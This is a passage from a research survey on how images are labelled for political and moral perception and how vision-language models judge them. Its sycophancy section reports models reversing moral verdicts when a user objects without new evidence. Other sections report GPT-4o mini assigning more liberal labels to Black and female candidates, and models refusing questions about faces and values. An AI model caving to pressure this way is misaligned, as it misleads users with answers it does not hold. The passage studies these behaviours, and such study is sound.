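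To create the labels, Sirotkina takes each image's average rating in one group, subtracts the average in the other, and calls the image "divergent" if the gap exceeds a threshold and "consensus" if it doesn't. The program tries several thresholds on the training images and keeps the one that best separates the two classes, so the choice isn't based on theory. Where necessary, it chooses the boundaries between groups the same way, so "young" may mean under 35, 40 or 45.

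The classifier describes each image with 1,666 numbers:

| Source | Numbers | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 512 | Visual content together with associations from captions |
| DINOv2 | 768 | Texture, shape and layout, learned without text |
| Caption by Google's Gemini | 300 | How prominent certain words are in the caption |
| Predictive words | 50 | Whether words linked to one class occur in the caption |
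| Political concepts | 24 | Flags, police, weapons, protest signs, a border wall and so on |
| Policy topics | 12 | Immigration, guns, climate and others |

A small neural network compresses these to 256 numbers, then computes a probability for each of the two classes. Ten copies of the network, trained on different parts of the data, vote on the answer. Sirotkina repeats the procedure with ten random seeds, which change how the data are divided and where training starts.

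The accuracy measure is stricter than the one in the earlier study. For each seed s, let a(s) and b(s) be the shares of the two classes that the classifier gets right on images held out of training. The reported figure is

median over the ten seeds of min(a(s), b(s))

or in other words, accuracy on whichever class is harder. A program that always answers "consensus" scores zero, however common consensus is.

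By this measure PVPS reached 68.7 percent for party, 78.9 percent for liberals against conservatives, and 78.5 percent for people who feel warmer towards one party than the other. It also worked when both groups had the same gender, reaching 82.0 percent for Democratic women against Republican women. For purely demographic splits such as age, gender or income it reached only 50 to 58 percent, little better than chance.

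The partisan result depends heavily on which partisans are compared. PVPS reached 74.1 percent for strong Democrats against strong Republicans, but only 54.5 percent for moderates of the two parties and 54.0 percent for weak partisans. A statement like "Republicans dislike this picture" may therefore describe committed Republicans but give little information about the rest of the party.

Removing the 24 political concepts reduced accuracy in predicting party by 3.0 percentage points, more than removing CLIP (2.8) or DINOv2 (1.9). Sirotkina concludes that the partisan signal comes from visual content, because removing the caption words lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. But the concepts also come from text, since a program finds them by searching Gemini's description of the image for keywords. The test shows that a list of politically relevant objects helps, and that a language model's description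 of the image is a workable way to get one.

Parts of the paper are hard to reconcile. The main text defines the classes as consensus and divergence, while an appendix describes them as images that one group or the other preferred, which is a different task. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on the two classes, so it should lie between them, but the appendix lists 84.0 percent overall for party and 68.7 and 69.6 percent for the two classes. One of the three example images shows soldiers at the border. According to the main text, most political comparisons for this image lean towards Republicans, but the full profile in the appendix has Democrats rating it higher, with 97 percent confidence.

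### How much of the gap is real?

PVPS did badly on demographic splits partly because the labels are unreliable. The gap for an image is the difference between two groups' average ratings, and each average depends on who happened to rate that image. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 30 people has a standard error of about 0.4. With eight people in each group, the standard error is 0.75, which is probably larger than many real differences.

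Split-half reliability measures this problem. Sirotkina randomly split the raters in each group in half, computed every image's gap from each half, and correlated the two sets of gaps. If the gaps were real and precisely measured, the correlation would be close to 1. It was 0.74 for party, 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender.

Sirotkina comments that no classifier can predict a target that is 80 percent noise. That is a little too pessimistic, because the correlation of 0.20 describes gaps based on half the raters, and the gaps are more reliable when everyone is included. A standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the reliability of the full data from the half-sample correlation r:

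R = 2r / (1 + r)

For gender this gives 0.33, so about two thirds of the variation is noise. The noise also limits how well any model can appear to do. Even a model that knew the true gap for every image would have a correlation of only √R with the measured gaps. If the gaps are normally distributed and the threshold is at the median, such a model would put a share of

1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π

of the images on the correct side.

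| Groups | Half-sample correlation | R with all raters | Highest possible correlation | Accuracy of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 87% |
| Young and old | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 73% |
| Women and men | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 70% |

Only the first column of numbers comes from Sirotkina, and the last is approximate because the actual thresholds may not be at the median. But the table suggests that noise is only part of the explanation, since a perfect model could reach about 70 percent on age and gender, and PVPS stayed below 58 percent. Noise in the training labels will also have made learning harder.

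A second reason is that the direction of the demographic gaps depends on the topic. Women rated 76 percent of the gun images higher than men did, and men rated 78 percent of the LGBTQ+ images higher than women did. A classifier trained on all topics therefore gets contradictory labels for similar-looking crowds.

Sirotkina built an extended version that learns from about 93,000 individual ratings as well as group averages. It predicts how two people who differ only in, say, age would rate an image, and combines the result with the original classifier's output. This raised accuracy to 68.9 percent for age, which is close to the estimated ceiling, and 62.0 percent for gender. Some of the gain may come from recognising the image's topic, since the gaps between groups vary strongly with topic. When Sirotkina tested the original classifier on immigration images alone, its accuracy was 52.3 percent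 for gender and 45.2 percent for age.

### Who finds a protest violent?

Sirotkina also applied PVPS to published datasets to see whether their findings would change. One contains protest photographs that Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo released in 2017. Their annotators compared pictures in pairs, and a statistical model turned the comparisons into a violence score for each picture. The scores correlated positively with the presence of fire (r = 0.59) and police (0.37) and negatively with protest signs (−0.49). The original study treated violence as a property of the picture.

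Sirotkina ran PVPS on 2,343 of these photographs. The higher a photograph's violence score, the more favourably PVPS predicted Republicans would rate it relative to Democrats. The correlation was 0.42 for party and ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 across all the pairs of groups tested. In Sirotkina's reading, perceived violence follows the same partisan lines as other evaluations of images.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears. PVPS takes "violence or conflict", "police", "peaceful gathering" and "signs or banners" as inputs, so its predictions could track violence scores even if every American agreed on which protests were violent. Democrats and Republicans might see the same amount of violence in a picture of a burning car and differ only in how they rate the picture. Won and colleagues did not record their annotators' politics, and Sirotkina acknowledges that the dataset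 therefore can't show whether supporters of the two parties would score violence differently.

The other reanalysis concerns about 8,000 images from tweets about Black Lives Matter. Casas and Webb Williams found in 2019 that images evoking enthusiasm or fear got more retweets, and images evoking sadness got fewer. Sirotkina let these effects vary with the PVPS prediction and found that enthusiasm raised retweets more for images that Democratic women were predicted to favour, while fear and disgust raised them more for images that Republican men were predicted to favour. Here too, nobody knows how the groups themselves felt. A single annotator supplied the emotion scores for most of the images, so the reanalysis often combines a predicted audience with one person's reaction.

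### One label or several

Sirotkina borrows from Federico Cabitza and colleagues a distinction between two versions of perspectivism, the practice of keeping annotators' disagreement in the data. In weak perspectivism, researchers accept that annotators differ and may give some of them more weight, but they still end up with one label per image. In strong perspectivism, they keep the whole distribution of answers, or a separate answer for each group, and try to predict that.

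The weak version suits questions with a correct answer. If four annotators count six people in a picture and one counts sixty, the one is probably wrong, and there is no reason to preserve the error. Statistical methods can estimate each annotator's reliability from how often they agree with the others, and weight their votes accordingly. A single label is also simpler to use and lets researchers compare models on the same test.

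The same methods can do harm on evaluative questions. If a few Republicans and many Democrats annotate pictures of immigration, the Republicans will often be outvoted, and a method that treats disagreement as unreliability will then give their answers even less weight. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, object to reducing judgements to a single "ground truth" for this kind of task, because it overlooks how far perceptions are socially constructed. As Sirotkina puts it, the single label favours whichever group is most common among the annotators. Sirotkina also cites several studies in which models trained on separate answers matched the distribution of human answers at least as well as models trained on majority votes.

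Strong perspectivism doesn't specify what information about disagreement to keep. Recording that 60 percent of annotators chose "positive" and 40 percent "negative" doesn't show who chose which, so a picture that divides the parties can have the same record as one that divides age groups. For this reason, Sirotkina trains a separate classifier for each pair of groups. PVPS covers 112 of the many possible pairs, but combinations such as Democratic women against Republican men leave only 200 to 400 usable images. If about 15 percent of these are held out for testing, as in the full dataset, the test set has 30 to 60 images in two classes, and misclassifying two or three more can lower the accuracy on one class by around ten percentage points.

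The searched thresholds add to the uncertainty because "divergent" can mean a different size of gap in each comparison, chosen to make the classes easier to separate. Ideology's ten-point lead over party could therefore partly reflect a more favorable threshold. The search never uses the test images, so it doesn't leak answers to the classifier.

The main risk of the strong version is preserving noise as if it were perspective, and the gender gaps show how easily this could happen. A dataset that reported women's and men's average ratings for each picture would seem to capture many perspectives, but around two thirds of the variation in the gap between those averages would be chance. Asking the same people twice, reporting split-half reliability, and leaving out groups with too few raters would reduce this risk. As the example of the workers who drew boxes around bicycles shows, these checks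 can't establish that a stable difference is a legitimate perspective, because that depends on whether the question has a correct answer.

It is also unclear how far these findings extend beyond immigration in the United States. At least 966 of the 1,264 PVPS images are about immigration, and the rest cover guns, LGBTQ+ rights, abortion and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. All the raters were American. Sirotkina notes that the United States is unusually polarised and that findings from a two-party system may not carry over to countries with several parties. A German image dataset would need more than one gap per picture. The Dutch evidence so far is about how people label political text and stances.

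## How are moral values in images labelled, and how well do models recover them?

A picture can divide Democrats and Republicans because they weigh different moral concerns. Some researchers have therefore labelled images by moral concern instead of by publisher or audience, mostly using the categories of Moral Foundations Theory. The labels depend on how the researchers chose the pictures, worded the question and combined the answers.

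### The Socio-Moral Image Database

Psychologists long studied moral judgement mainly with written stories. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018) offers 2,941 photographs as an alternative. The researchers asked 476 online workers, mostly American, to search Flickr and Wikimedia Commons for pictures of concepts such as theft, obedience and teamwork. After other workers screened the results, the researchers removed cartoons and any picture with a famous person, a logo or text that viewers would need to read. These exclusions make SMID a fairly clean test of what a photograph conveys by itself, but they leave out much of what campaigns publish, such as candidates and slogans.

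The raters, 1,812 American online workers and 904 Australian students, gave about 820,000 ratings from 1 to 5. For each moral foundation, they rated how much a picture made them think about a concept such as "loyalty / betrayal". They answered a separate question about whether the picture showed something immoral or moral. A high loyalty score therefore means that the picture made raters think about loyalty or betrayal, whether the people in it seemed loyal or treacherous.

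Individual raters often disagreed. Crone and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from differences between the pictures. It was highest for care and lowest for fairness. On average it was below 0.40 for all five foundations, so more than 60 percent of the variation came from something other than the picture, such as how a rater understood "fairness" or used the scale.

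Averages are much more reliable, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

which is the general form of the Spearman–Brown correction. Even if r is only 0.2, the average of 35 ratings (about as many as each picture got per question) has a reliability of 0.90. A second panel recruited in the same way would produce similar averages, even though any two of its members might disagree.

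Crone and colleagues made sure that at least five liberals, five conservatives and five others from the American sample rated every picture on every question. This keeps one side from dominating the average, but the groups are too small to measure a partisan gap for a single picture.

The foundations also overlap. Across pictures, the average ratings for every pair of foundations correlated above 0.5. The correlation between care and fairness was 0.58, but when calculated separately for each rater it averaged 0.32, and it was negative for 11 percent of raters. Pictures that represent only one foundation were rare, so a single-foundation label usually omits others that viewers also associated with the picture.

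### From ratings to virtue and vice

Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, used SMID to retrain CLIP so that images and captions with similar moral content get similar vectors. They first turned the ratings into three categories for each foundation. A picture whose relevance to the foundation is above 2.84 counts as a virtue if its moral rating is above 3.5 and as a vice if its moral rating is below 2.5. A picture counts as neutral if its relevance is below 2.15 and its moral rating is between 2.5 and 3.5. Condez and colleagues dropped pictures that fitted no category on any foundation, which left 2,401.

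These rules handle contested pictures badly. SMID has only one moral rating per picture, so a picture can't be labelled a virtue on one foundation and a vice on another. The soldiers at the border wall, for example, could not count as both loyal and harmful. If liberals rated a picture 1 and conservatives rated it 5, the average would be 3, and a picture with that average and high relevance fits none of the categories. The procedure therefore tends to filter out the pictures whose ratings depend most on the rater's politics. Condez and colleagues acknowledge that averaging erases cultural differences in moral judgement.

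Because 2,401 pictures are too few for this kind of training, Condez and colleagues trained a classifier on them and used it to label images from ImageNet and LAION-400M. The classifier supplied the moral labels for about 84 percent of the final 15,000 images. A captioning model then described each image, and each caption was given its image's label, so nobody judged the morality of the captions.

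To check the classifier's labels, Condez and colleagues had university students label 200 of the images as virtue, neutral or vice, with three students per image. They compared the students' majority choice with the classifier's using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.45 for care, 0.34 for loyalty, 0.23 for fairness, 0.22 for purity and 0.02 for authority. Their conclusion that the classifier captures genuine moral patterns is defensible for care, but on authority the classifier matched the students no better than chance, despite doing well on held-out SMID pictures. A model trained on these labels may learn a notion of authority that people wouldn't recognise.

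### Adding moral overlap to CLIP's training

MoralCLIP keeps CLIP's usual penalty for mismatched images and captions and adds a moral one:

L = (1 − λ) × L_CLIP + λ × L_moral

The weight λ was 0.4 in the best version. The moral penalty is the average, over pairs of an image i and another image's caption j, of

(s(i, j)/τ − m(i, j))²

where s(i, j) is again the cosine similarity, τ is fixed at 0.07, and m(i, j) is the overlap of their moral labels:

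m(i, j) = 2 × (number of shared labels / number of labels in either) − 1

The overlap, m, is 1 if the image and caption have identical labels and −1 if they share none. If the image is labelled "care, virtue" and "loyalty, virtue" and the caption only "care, virtue", they share one label out of two, so m is 0. Training moves the similarity between the image and caption towards m, whatever the scenes look like. When Condez and colleagues searched with a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, plain CLIP returned other black-and-white photographs, while MoralCLIP returned images of people working together and of a person with a dog.

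The formula divides the cosine by 0.07, so a cosine of just 0.07 reaches the target of 1. This probably explains why MoralCLIP's similarities between images and captions are so low. Condez and colleagues attribute the low similarities to the model's abstract moral focus and the inherited caption labels.

The models were tested on a search task, where a result counted as relevant if it shared at least one moral label with the query. The scores are mean average precision, which reaches 100 if all relevant items rank above all irrelevant ones for every query.

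| Search | Plain CLIP | CLIP trained on the same pairs without moral labels | MoralCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to image | 42.1 | 42.4 | 71.7 |
| Text to text | 38.7 | 41.0 | 61.8 |
| Image to text | 39.8 | 41.3 | 64.4 |
| Text to image | 39.9 | 41.1 | 66.8 |

Additional training on moral images made little difference by itself, so the gain comes from the labels. This is good evidence that a model can learn an average panel's moral categories from pixels, but weaker evidence about text. Condez and colleagues suggest that images did better than text partly because they contain more explicit moral cues, but the captions were also at a disadvantage because their labels describe the images rather than the captions.

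### Generated scenes and real photographs

Two newer datasets test how vision-language models answer when asked for a moral judgement. MM-MoralBench has 4,640 pairs of images and instructions covering six moral foundations, including liberty. An image generator made the scenes from short written scenarios that psychologists use to study moral foundations, and added dialogue helps tell the story. Models have to judge whether the behaviour is wrong, name the foundation or choose a response. Starting from written scenarios lets the researchers control which violation each item is about, but the label describes the scenario, and the generated picture may not show that violation.

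*MORALISE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses real photographs paired with text. Graduate students in machine learning collected the 2,481 image-text pairs from sites such as Reddit and Pinterest. Each pair has a label, "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", and the students also assigned topics from a list of 13. The list draws on the psychologist Elliot Turiel's domain theory, which separates harm and injustice from breaches of convention and from personal choices, but several topics share their names with moral foundations.

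Lin and colleagues accepted a label only if at least 83 percent of the annotators agreed. Otherwise two senior experts decided, and the team discarded the pair if the experts couldn't agree. Agreement within such a narrow group of annotators doesn't make a label neutral. For example, a display of vulgar toys outside the White House is labelled a sanctity violation, but some viewers would call it a legitimate protest.

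### Do models miss the concerns that conservatives stress?

Lin and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and 16 open ones, all from 2025 or earlier. The models first judged whether the behaviour was wrong, then named the topic it violated. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the topics closest to the moral foundations.

| Topic | Wrong or not: OpenAI | Wrong or not: open models | Which topic: OpenAI | Which topic: open models |
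|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 87.5 | 81.9 | 45.3 | 33.4 |
| Harm | 87.1 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 75.3 |
| Fairness | 90.2 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 45.7 |
| Loyalty | 87.1 | 86.6 | 70.7 | 35.9 |
| Authority | 92.2 | 83.7 | 61.0 | 39.6 |
| Sanctity | 79.9 | 81.1 | 56.9 | 32.7 |
| Liberty | 81.6 | 81.9 | 59.4 | 29.9 |

Conservatives stress loyalty, authority and sanctity more than liberals do, but the models' errors in judging right and wrong are not concentrated on these topics. OpenAI's models averaged 86.4 percent on these three topics and 88.3 percent on care, harm and fairness. The open models averaged 83.8 percent on the first group and 80.3 percent on the second. OpenAI's models did worst on sanctity, but authority was among their strongest topics.

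Which moral topics models name best depends on how the topics are grouped. OpenAI's models averaged 63 percent on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and 59 percent on care and fairness, or 69 percent with harm included. Moral Foundations Theory treats care and harm as two ends of one foundation, but Moralise lists them separately, so a model that answers "harm" for an image of a neglected child can be marked wrong if the label is "care". Some of the apparent weakness on care may come from this split.

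These scores measure agreement with graduate students, who may judge sanctity differently from religious conservatives. Open-ended tasks could also reveal skews that don't show up in multiple choice. In *Tales of Morality*, Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues compared stories that people and models wrote about morally annotated images. The people's stories drew on the moral foundations in a more balanced way than the models' stories did.

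### When the user disagrees

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tested whether models change their moral judgements under pressure, which matters because a score based on first answers treats those answers as the model's judgement. They showed 13 models a picture and had them choose between "not morally wrong" and "morally wrong". Then they showed the picture again with a message that disputed the answer but offered no new evidence. They used 600 pictures from MM-MoralBench and 1,264 caption-free pictures from Moralise, which they report has 2,528 images in total.

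After the objection, the models flipped their verdicts an average of 23 percent of the time on Moralise and 33 percent on MM-MoralBench. On Moralise, the rate ranged from 2.5 percent for GPT-4o to 65.6 percent for InternVL3.5-38B, an open model. GPT-4o's rate understates how often it changed its answer, because Rabby and colleagues count a flip only if both answers are definite. The share of pictures on which it gave no definite verdict rose from 22 percent to 45 percent after the objection, so it abandoned many verdicts without reversing them.

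Rabby and colleagues report that models moved from "not wrong" to "wrong" more often than the other way. On Moralise this was significant for six models, while four moved significantly in the opposite direction and three showed no clear difference. These comparisons use the raw numbers of flips, which depend on how often a model gave each verdict to begin with. Dividing the flips by the first verdicts gives a different picture for some models:

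| Model, on Moralise | First verdict "not wrong" | Share of these that flipped | First verdict "wrong" | Share of these that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 77% | 82% | 23% | 10% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 11% | 100% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56% | 32% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50% | 4% | 50% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 47% | 4% | 51% | 3% |

LLaVA-v1.6 changed more verdicts to "not wrong" than away from it. But it started with very few "not wrong" verdicts and changed all of them, so those were the more likely to change. Qwen3-VL-32B leans the other way. The models do not all yield in the same direction.

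On Moralise, the objection made every model less accurate, although the drop was not significant for Qwen-VL-Max. The published error rates imply that InternVL3.5-38B was right on 61 percent of the pictures before the objection and 52 percent after it.

The accuracy figures for MM-MoralBench are harder to trust. Half of the 600 pictures are labelled "wrong" and half "not wrong", so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, but most models scored lower. Qwen2-VL-2B at first answered "not wrong" for 90 percent of the pictures labelled "wrong" and for only 56 percent of those labelled "not wrong", an accuracy of 33 percent. A coding error that swapped the labels would explain this result better than a lack of moral information in the pictures, which should have left accuracy close to 50 percent. Such an error would not affect the flip rates, which don't depend on the labels.

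The tone of the message mattered a great deal. On a subset of 130 Moralise pictures, the four models tested almost never changed their verdict when the message made a gentle suggestion instead of disagreeing strongly. Flips were also rare on 100 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, at 0 to 6 percent. Rabby and colleagues conclude that moral content makes models more sycophantic, but the everyday photographs may simply be easier to judge.

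They also tried discarding the conversation after an objection and asking afresh about five versions of the input. One version kept the original picture and reworded the prompt, while the others cropped, flipped or slightly rotated the picture or raised its contrast. If at least three votes were valid and 60 percent of them agreed, the majority became the verdict. For InternVL3.5-38B on Moralise, this cut the share of changed verdicts from 65.6 to 7.0 percent. Because the model never saw the user's objection, the remaining changes come from small differences in the picture or prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues likewise found in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) that moral verdicts often flip after simple changes that leave the moral situation intact.

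A single answer is therefore poor evidence of how a model interprets an image, at least for the less stable models. It would be better to collect several independent answers to neutral prompts and count how many agree. Even a consistent answer can be wrong, or can be based on something other than the image.

### Is the moral content in the picture?

Moralise allows a partial test because its annotators recorded whether the text or the image mainly conveys each violation. Lin and colleagues found that models were more accurate, and differed less from one another, when the text conveyed the violation. Some violations are hard to convey without text. In one example of a reciprocity violation, a neighbour accepted help and later ignored requests for it, which a photograph of the two neighbours cannot show. In another example, a child is hungry at school because of a parent's neglect. Without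 the caption, a viewer might blame the parent, poverty or the school, depending perhaps on the viewer's politics.

Images can convey some moral content without text. SMID's raters saw no captions, and their average ratings were still reliable. Qwen-VL-Max's first answers on the caption-free Moralise pictures were right about 78 percent of the time, based on Rabby and colleagues' published error rates. *Visual Moral Inference and Communication* (2026) found that text-only models could not adequately infer people's moral judgements of images.

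Annotators' expectations can also influence their labels. *Predictive cues elicit a liminal confirmation bias in the moral evaluation* reports this effect in a small experiment in which 30 students in Japan saw a cue before rating SMID photographs. To separate these influences, researchers could have comparable groups label the picture alone, the caption alone and both together. If a "care" label appears only when the caption is present, a model shown only the picture has not made a mistake by missing it.

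## Which politics do models assign to the people and symbols they see?

Changing a picture while keeping the words the same is one way to find out what the picture contributes to a model's answer. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) did this in *Demographic Biases in Political Ideology Attribution by Vision-Language Models* by changing only the candidate's face in a campaign advertisement.

### One advertisement, forty faces

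The advertisement used a Facebook template. It included a request to endorse the candidate, an offer of a free window sticker and a notice that people could vote that day, but it mentioned no party or policy. The faces came from a database of computer-generated portraits that vary in perceived race, with controls for other visual features. Lee and colleagues used ten faces each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In each group, five faces had high ratings and five had low ratings for racial prototypicality, meaning how typical a face looks of its racial group.

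In December 2024 they showed the advertisements to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which the paper often calls "GPT-4". One prompt asked for a caption ending with the candidate's political views, and another asked for those views directly. Two further versions told the model to imagine being the person in the picture. All four told it to choose from very conservative, conservative, moderate, liberal and very liberal, "even if the ad is brief". They collected 50 answers per face for each prompt, 8,000 in total.

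Lee and colleagues removed 174 refusals and 20 answers that fitted none of the labels. Of the remaining 7,806, 44.5 percent were liberal or very liberal, 54.0 percent were moderate and 1.4 percent were conservative or very conservative. (The paper lists 1,992 "liberal" answers, but its subgroup counts and its percentage both imply 1,922.) In 3,919 answers about Black candidates, the model never called the candidate conservative.

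To estimate the effect of race and gender, Lee and colleagues scored the labels from −2 (very conservative) to 2 (very liberal) and fitted

score = a + b × group + u(face) + error

The term u(face) accounts for some faces getting more liberal answers than others in the same group. Without it, the 200 answers about one face would count as 200 independent pieces of evidence about race. Black candidates scored 0.44 points higher than White candidates (standard error 0.083), and women scored 0.41 points higher than men (0.088).

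When the model included both race and gender, White men averaged 0.18, slightly left of moderate. White women scored 0.46 higher than White men, Black men 0.49 higher and Black women 0.85 higher, which put the average for Black women at 1.03, or "liberal". The differences for White women and Black men add up to 0.95, more than the 0.85 for Black women, so being both Black and a woman produced no extra shift to the left.

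Lee and colleagues expected more typically Black faces to get more liberal labels and more typically White faces to get more conservative ones. They found no such effect (−0.005 points, p = 0.98), and suggest that the model reacts to racial category and not to how typical a face looks. With a standard error of 0.17, the true effect could be about 0.3 points in either direction, so the null result is weak evidence by itself. The paper's power analysis assumes more than 90 images per group, but the study used ten. After accounting for race and gender, faces differed from one another by a standard deviation of only 0.16 points, which is better support for their suggestion.

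The prompt affected the score more than the candidate's face did. Asking the model to imagine being the candidate raised the score by 0.65 points, and asking for a caption instead of a direct answer raised it by 0.29. Lee and colleagues describe these increases as stronger bias, but they report no test of whether the gap between groups also grew. The imagination prompts also change the task, because the model has to write convincingly as the candidate instead of judging an advertisement.

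### Skew, difference and exaggeration

These results could mean that the model leans left overall, that it treats groups differently, or that it exaggerates real differences between groups. Testing each possibility requires a different comparison.

For this model and this advertisement, the experiment alone is enough to establish that the model treats groups differently. In one sample answer, the model called a candidate liberal because of the "focus on community engagement", but every candidate had the same text, so the text can't explain why Black candidates got more liberal labels. Missing answers can't explain it either, since Lee and colleagues lost only 81 of 4,000 answers for Black candidates and 113 of 4,000 for White ones.

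An overall political skew is a systematic tendency to choose one side's labels more often than the evidence warrants. It is harder to establish because it requires knowing what the evidence warrants. Lee and colleagues compare the answers with surveys. In Gallup's *U.S. Political Ideology Steady; Conservatives, Moderates Tie* (2022), which uses the same five labels, 36 percent of American adults called themselves conservative, 37 percent moderate and 25 percent liberal. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) puts the figures for 2025 at 35, 33 and 28 percent. A model that chooses a conservative label 1.4 percent of the time is far below the conservative share in both surveys.

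But the advertisement itself might suggest a side, because a reader could associate a free sticker and an appeal to vote with Democrats. The study didn't test a second advertisement or a version without a face, which would show how much of the lean comes from the text. Some evidence suggests that the model leans left even without a face. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini worked only with text and gave a liberal affiliation to 499 of 500 men and all 500 women. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) also reports left-leaning or centrist tendencies in language models.

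The forced choice makes the size of the skew uncertain too. Without a "cannot tell" option, "moderate" may mean that the candidate looks centrist or that the advertisement gives no clue. The missing option can't easily explain why the skew is liberal, because 97 percent of the answers that were not "moderate" were liberal. People don't necessarily share this skew. When Xi and colleagues had people guess the party of white male politicians, half of them Republicans, 58 percent of the guesses were Republican.

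To show that the model exaggerates, one has to compare its gap between groups with the real gap. Gallup's survey makes this possible:

| Group | Model's labels: conservative / moderate / liberal | Gallup, 2021: conservative / moderate / liberal |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 / 41 / 59% | 20 / 51 / 26% |
| White | 3 / 67 / 30% | 42 / 34 / 23% |
| Women | 0 / 42 / 58% | 32 / 37 / 29% |
| Men | 3 / 66 / 31% | 41 / 37 / 20% |

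Dividing the model's gap by the survey's gap gives a ratio above 1 if the model exaggerates and below 1 if it understates. The result depends heavily on which gap one chooses:

| Gap between groups, in percentage points | Model | Survey | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of liberals, Black and White | 28.6 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Share of conservatives, Black and White | 2.9 | 22 | 0.1 |
| Liberals minus conservatives, Black and White | 31.5 | 25 | 1.3 |
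| Share of liberals, women and men | 26.2 | 9 | 2.9 |
| Share of conservatives, women and men | 2.6 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Liberals minus conservatives, women and men | 28.8 | 18 | 1.6 |

The measures that use both ends of the scale suggest that the model moderately exaggerated group differences, more for gender than for race. Lee and colleagues write that it "substantially exaggerated" them and point to how rarely it called Black people conservative, but this is poor evidence for exaggeration. The share it called conservative was 20 points too low for Black candidates and 39 points too low for White ones, which shrinks the gap between them. The ratio of 9.5 is also sensitive to small errors, because it divides by a survey gap of only 3 points.

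Even this comparison assumes that the model should give labels in proportion to how common they are, although its fifty answers describe one invented face rather than fifty people. A model that always gave the most common label for each race in Gallup's table would call every Black candidate moderate and every White candidate conservative. Its gap would be very large, even though each answer would be the best guess for someone who knew only the candidate's race. Because the candidates don't exist, no true answers could show which strategy is more accurate.

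The general public may also be the wrong baseline for candidates. In the House elected in 2024, 85 percent of members from racial and ethnic minorities were Democrats, while the whole chamber was split about evenly, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Minorities hold 28 percent of the seats, so about 36 percent of the White members must be Democrats, a gap of nearly 50 points. The Fulcrum counted 110 Democrats and 40 Republicans among the women elected to that Congress, and none of the Black women is a Republican, according to Pew Research Center figures. Party is not the same as ideology, and members of Congress are not typical of everyone who runs for office. But compared with these figures, the model's racial gap might look too small.

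People also use race as a political cue. *Photographic home styles in Congress* (2016) describes an experiment that varied who stood next to Lou Barletta, a Republican congressman, in photographs. When he posed beside Black people, 62 percent of respondents guessed that he was a Democrat, compared with 36 to 44 percent for the other photographs. Lee and colleagues did not show their advertisements to people, so their study doesn't establish whether GPT-4o mini relies on race more than human viewers do.

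### What is known about newer models

No one appears to have replicated this experiment on a 2026 vision-language model. Refusals may be one obstacle. Lee and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because, they write, safety measures kept those models from responding to human faces. More recently, Howard and colleagues found that Gemma 4, an open model from Google, refused to answer over 90 percent of their questions about people's values.

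The closest recent evidence comes from studies of text, which can use real people whose votes are known. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model the race, gender, age, education, ideology and political attention of Americans who had answered an election survey. The models predicted individual votes with about 85 percent accuracy, but the predicted Democratic share of a group could be wrong by 10 points or more.

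Qi and colleagues then left out one piece of information at a time. Without gender, the largest error for a gender group fell by 42 percent for Claude and 22 percent for Llama. Without race, the average error for racial groups rose by more than 40 percent. Neither change lowered individual accuracy. This suggests that the models gave gender too much weight, while race improved their estimates of how groups vote. A model can therefore respond to race without overstating its importance, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the GPT-4o mini experiment. Correcting these errors isn't simple, because adding an instruction to be fair could double the error for a group.

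Other text studies suggest that models exaggerate how strongly politics predicts other attitudes. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views account for about 10 percent of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but for 60 to 69 percent in answers that models wrote on behalf of such people. This finding does not cover how faces predict politics.

The direction of a group effect can also change from model to model. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) had models answer political questions as a man or a woman. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved left in both roles, but further as a man, which is the reverse of the gender effect in GPT-4o mini's answers to the advertisement. Llama 3.3 did not move as a man and hardly moved as a woman. So there is little reason to expect the effects of 0.44 and 0.41 points to carry over to a newer model, although at least some newer models will probably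 show some group effect.

### Comparing a model with its peers

*VISTA* compares models with one another, since surveys offer no baseline for what a model should write about a picture of a feminist march. It collects ten answers from each of six models for every pairing of an image with a neutral prompt, then looks for cases where one model gives nearly the same answer every time while the others answer differently.

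For each pair, they pooled all 60 answers and had a language model judge which ones meant the same thing. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, and chains of such links can join further answers to it. If P(C) is the share of a model's answers in cluster C, the spread of its answers is their semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

This is zero if all ten answers fall into one cluster. The researchers turn it into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

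confidence = ½ × (1 − SE / log 10) + ½ × share of answers in the model's largest cluster

They also measure how far the model's distribution over the clusters is from the average distribution of the other five. The measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The suspicion score is

suspicion = confidence × distance

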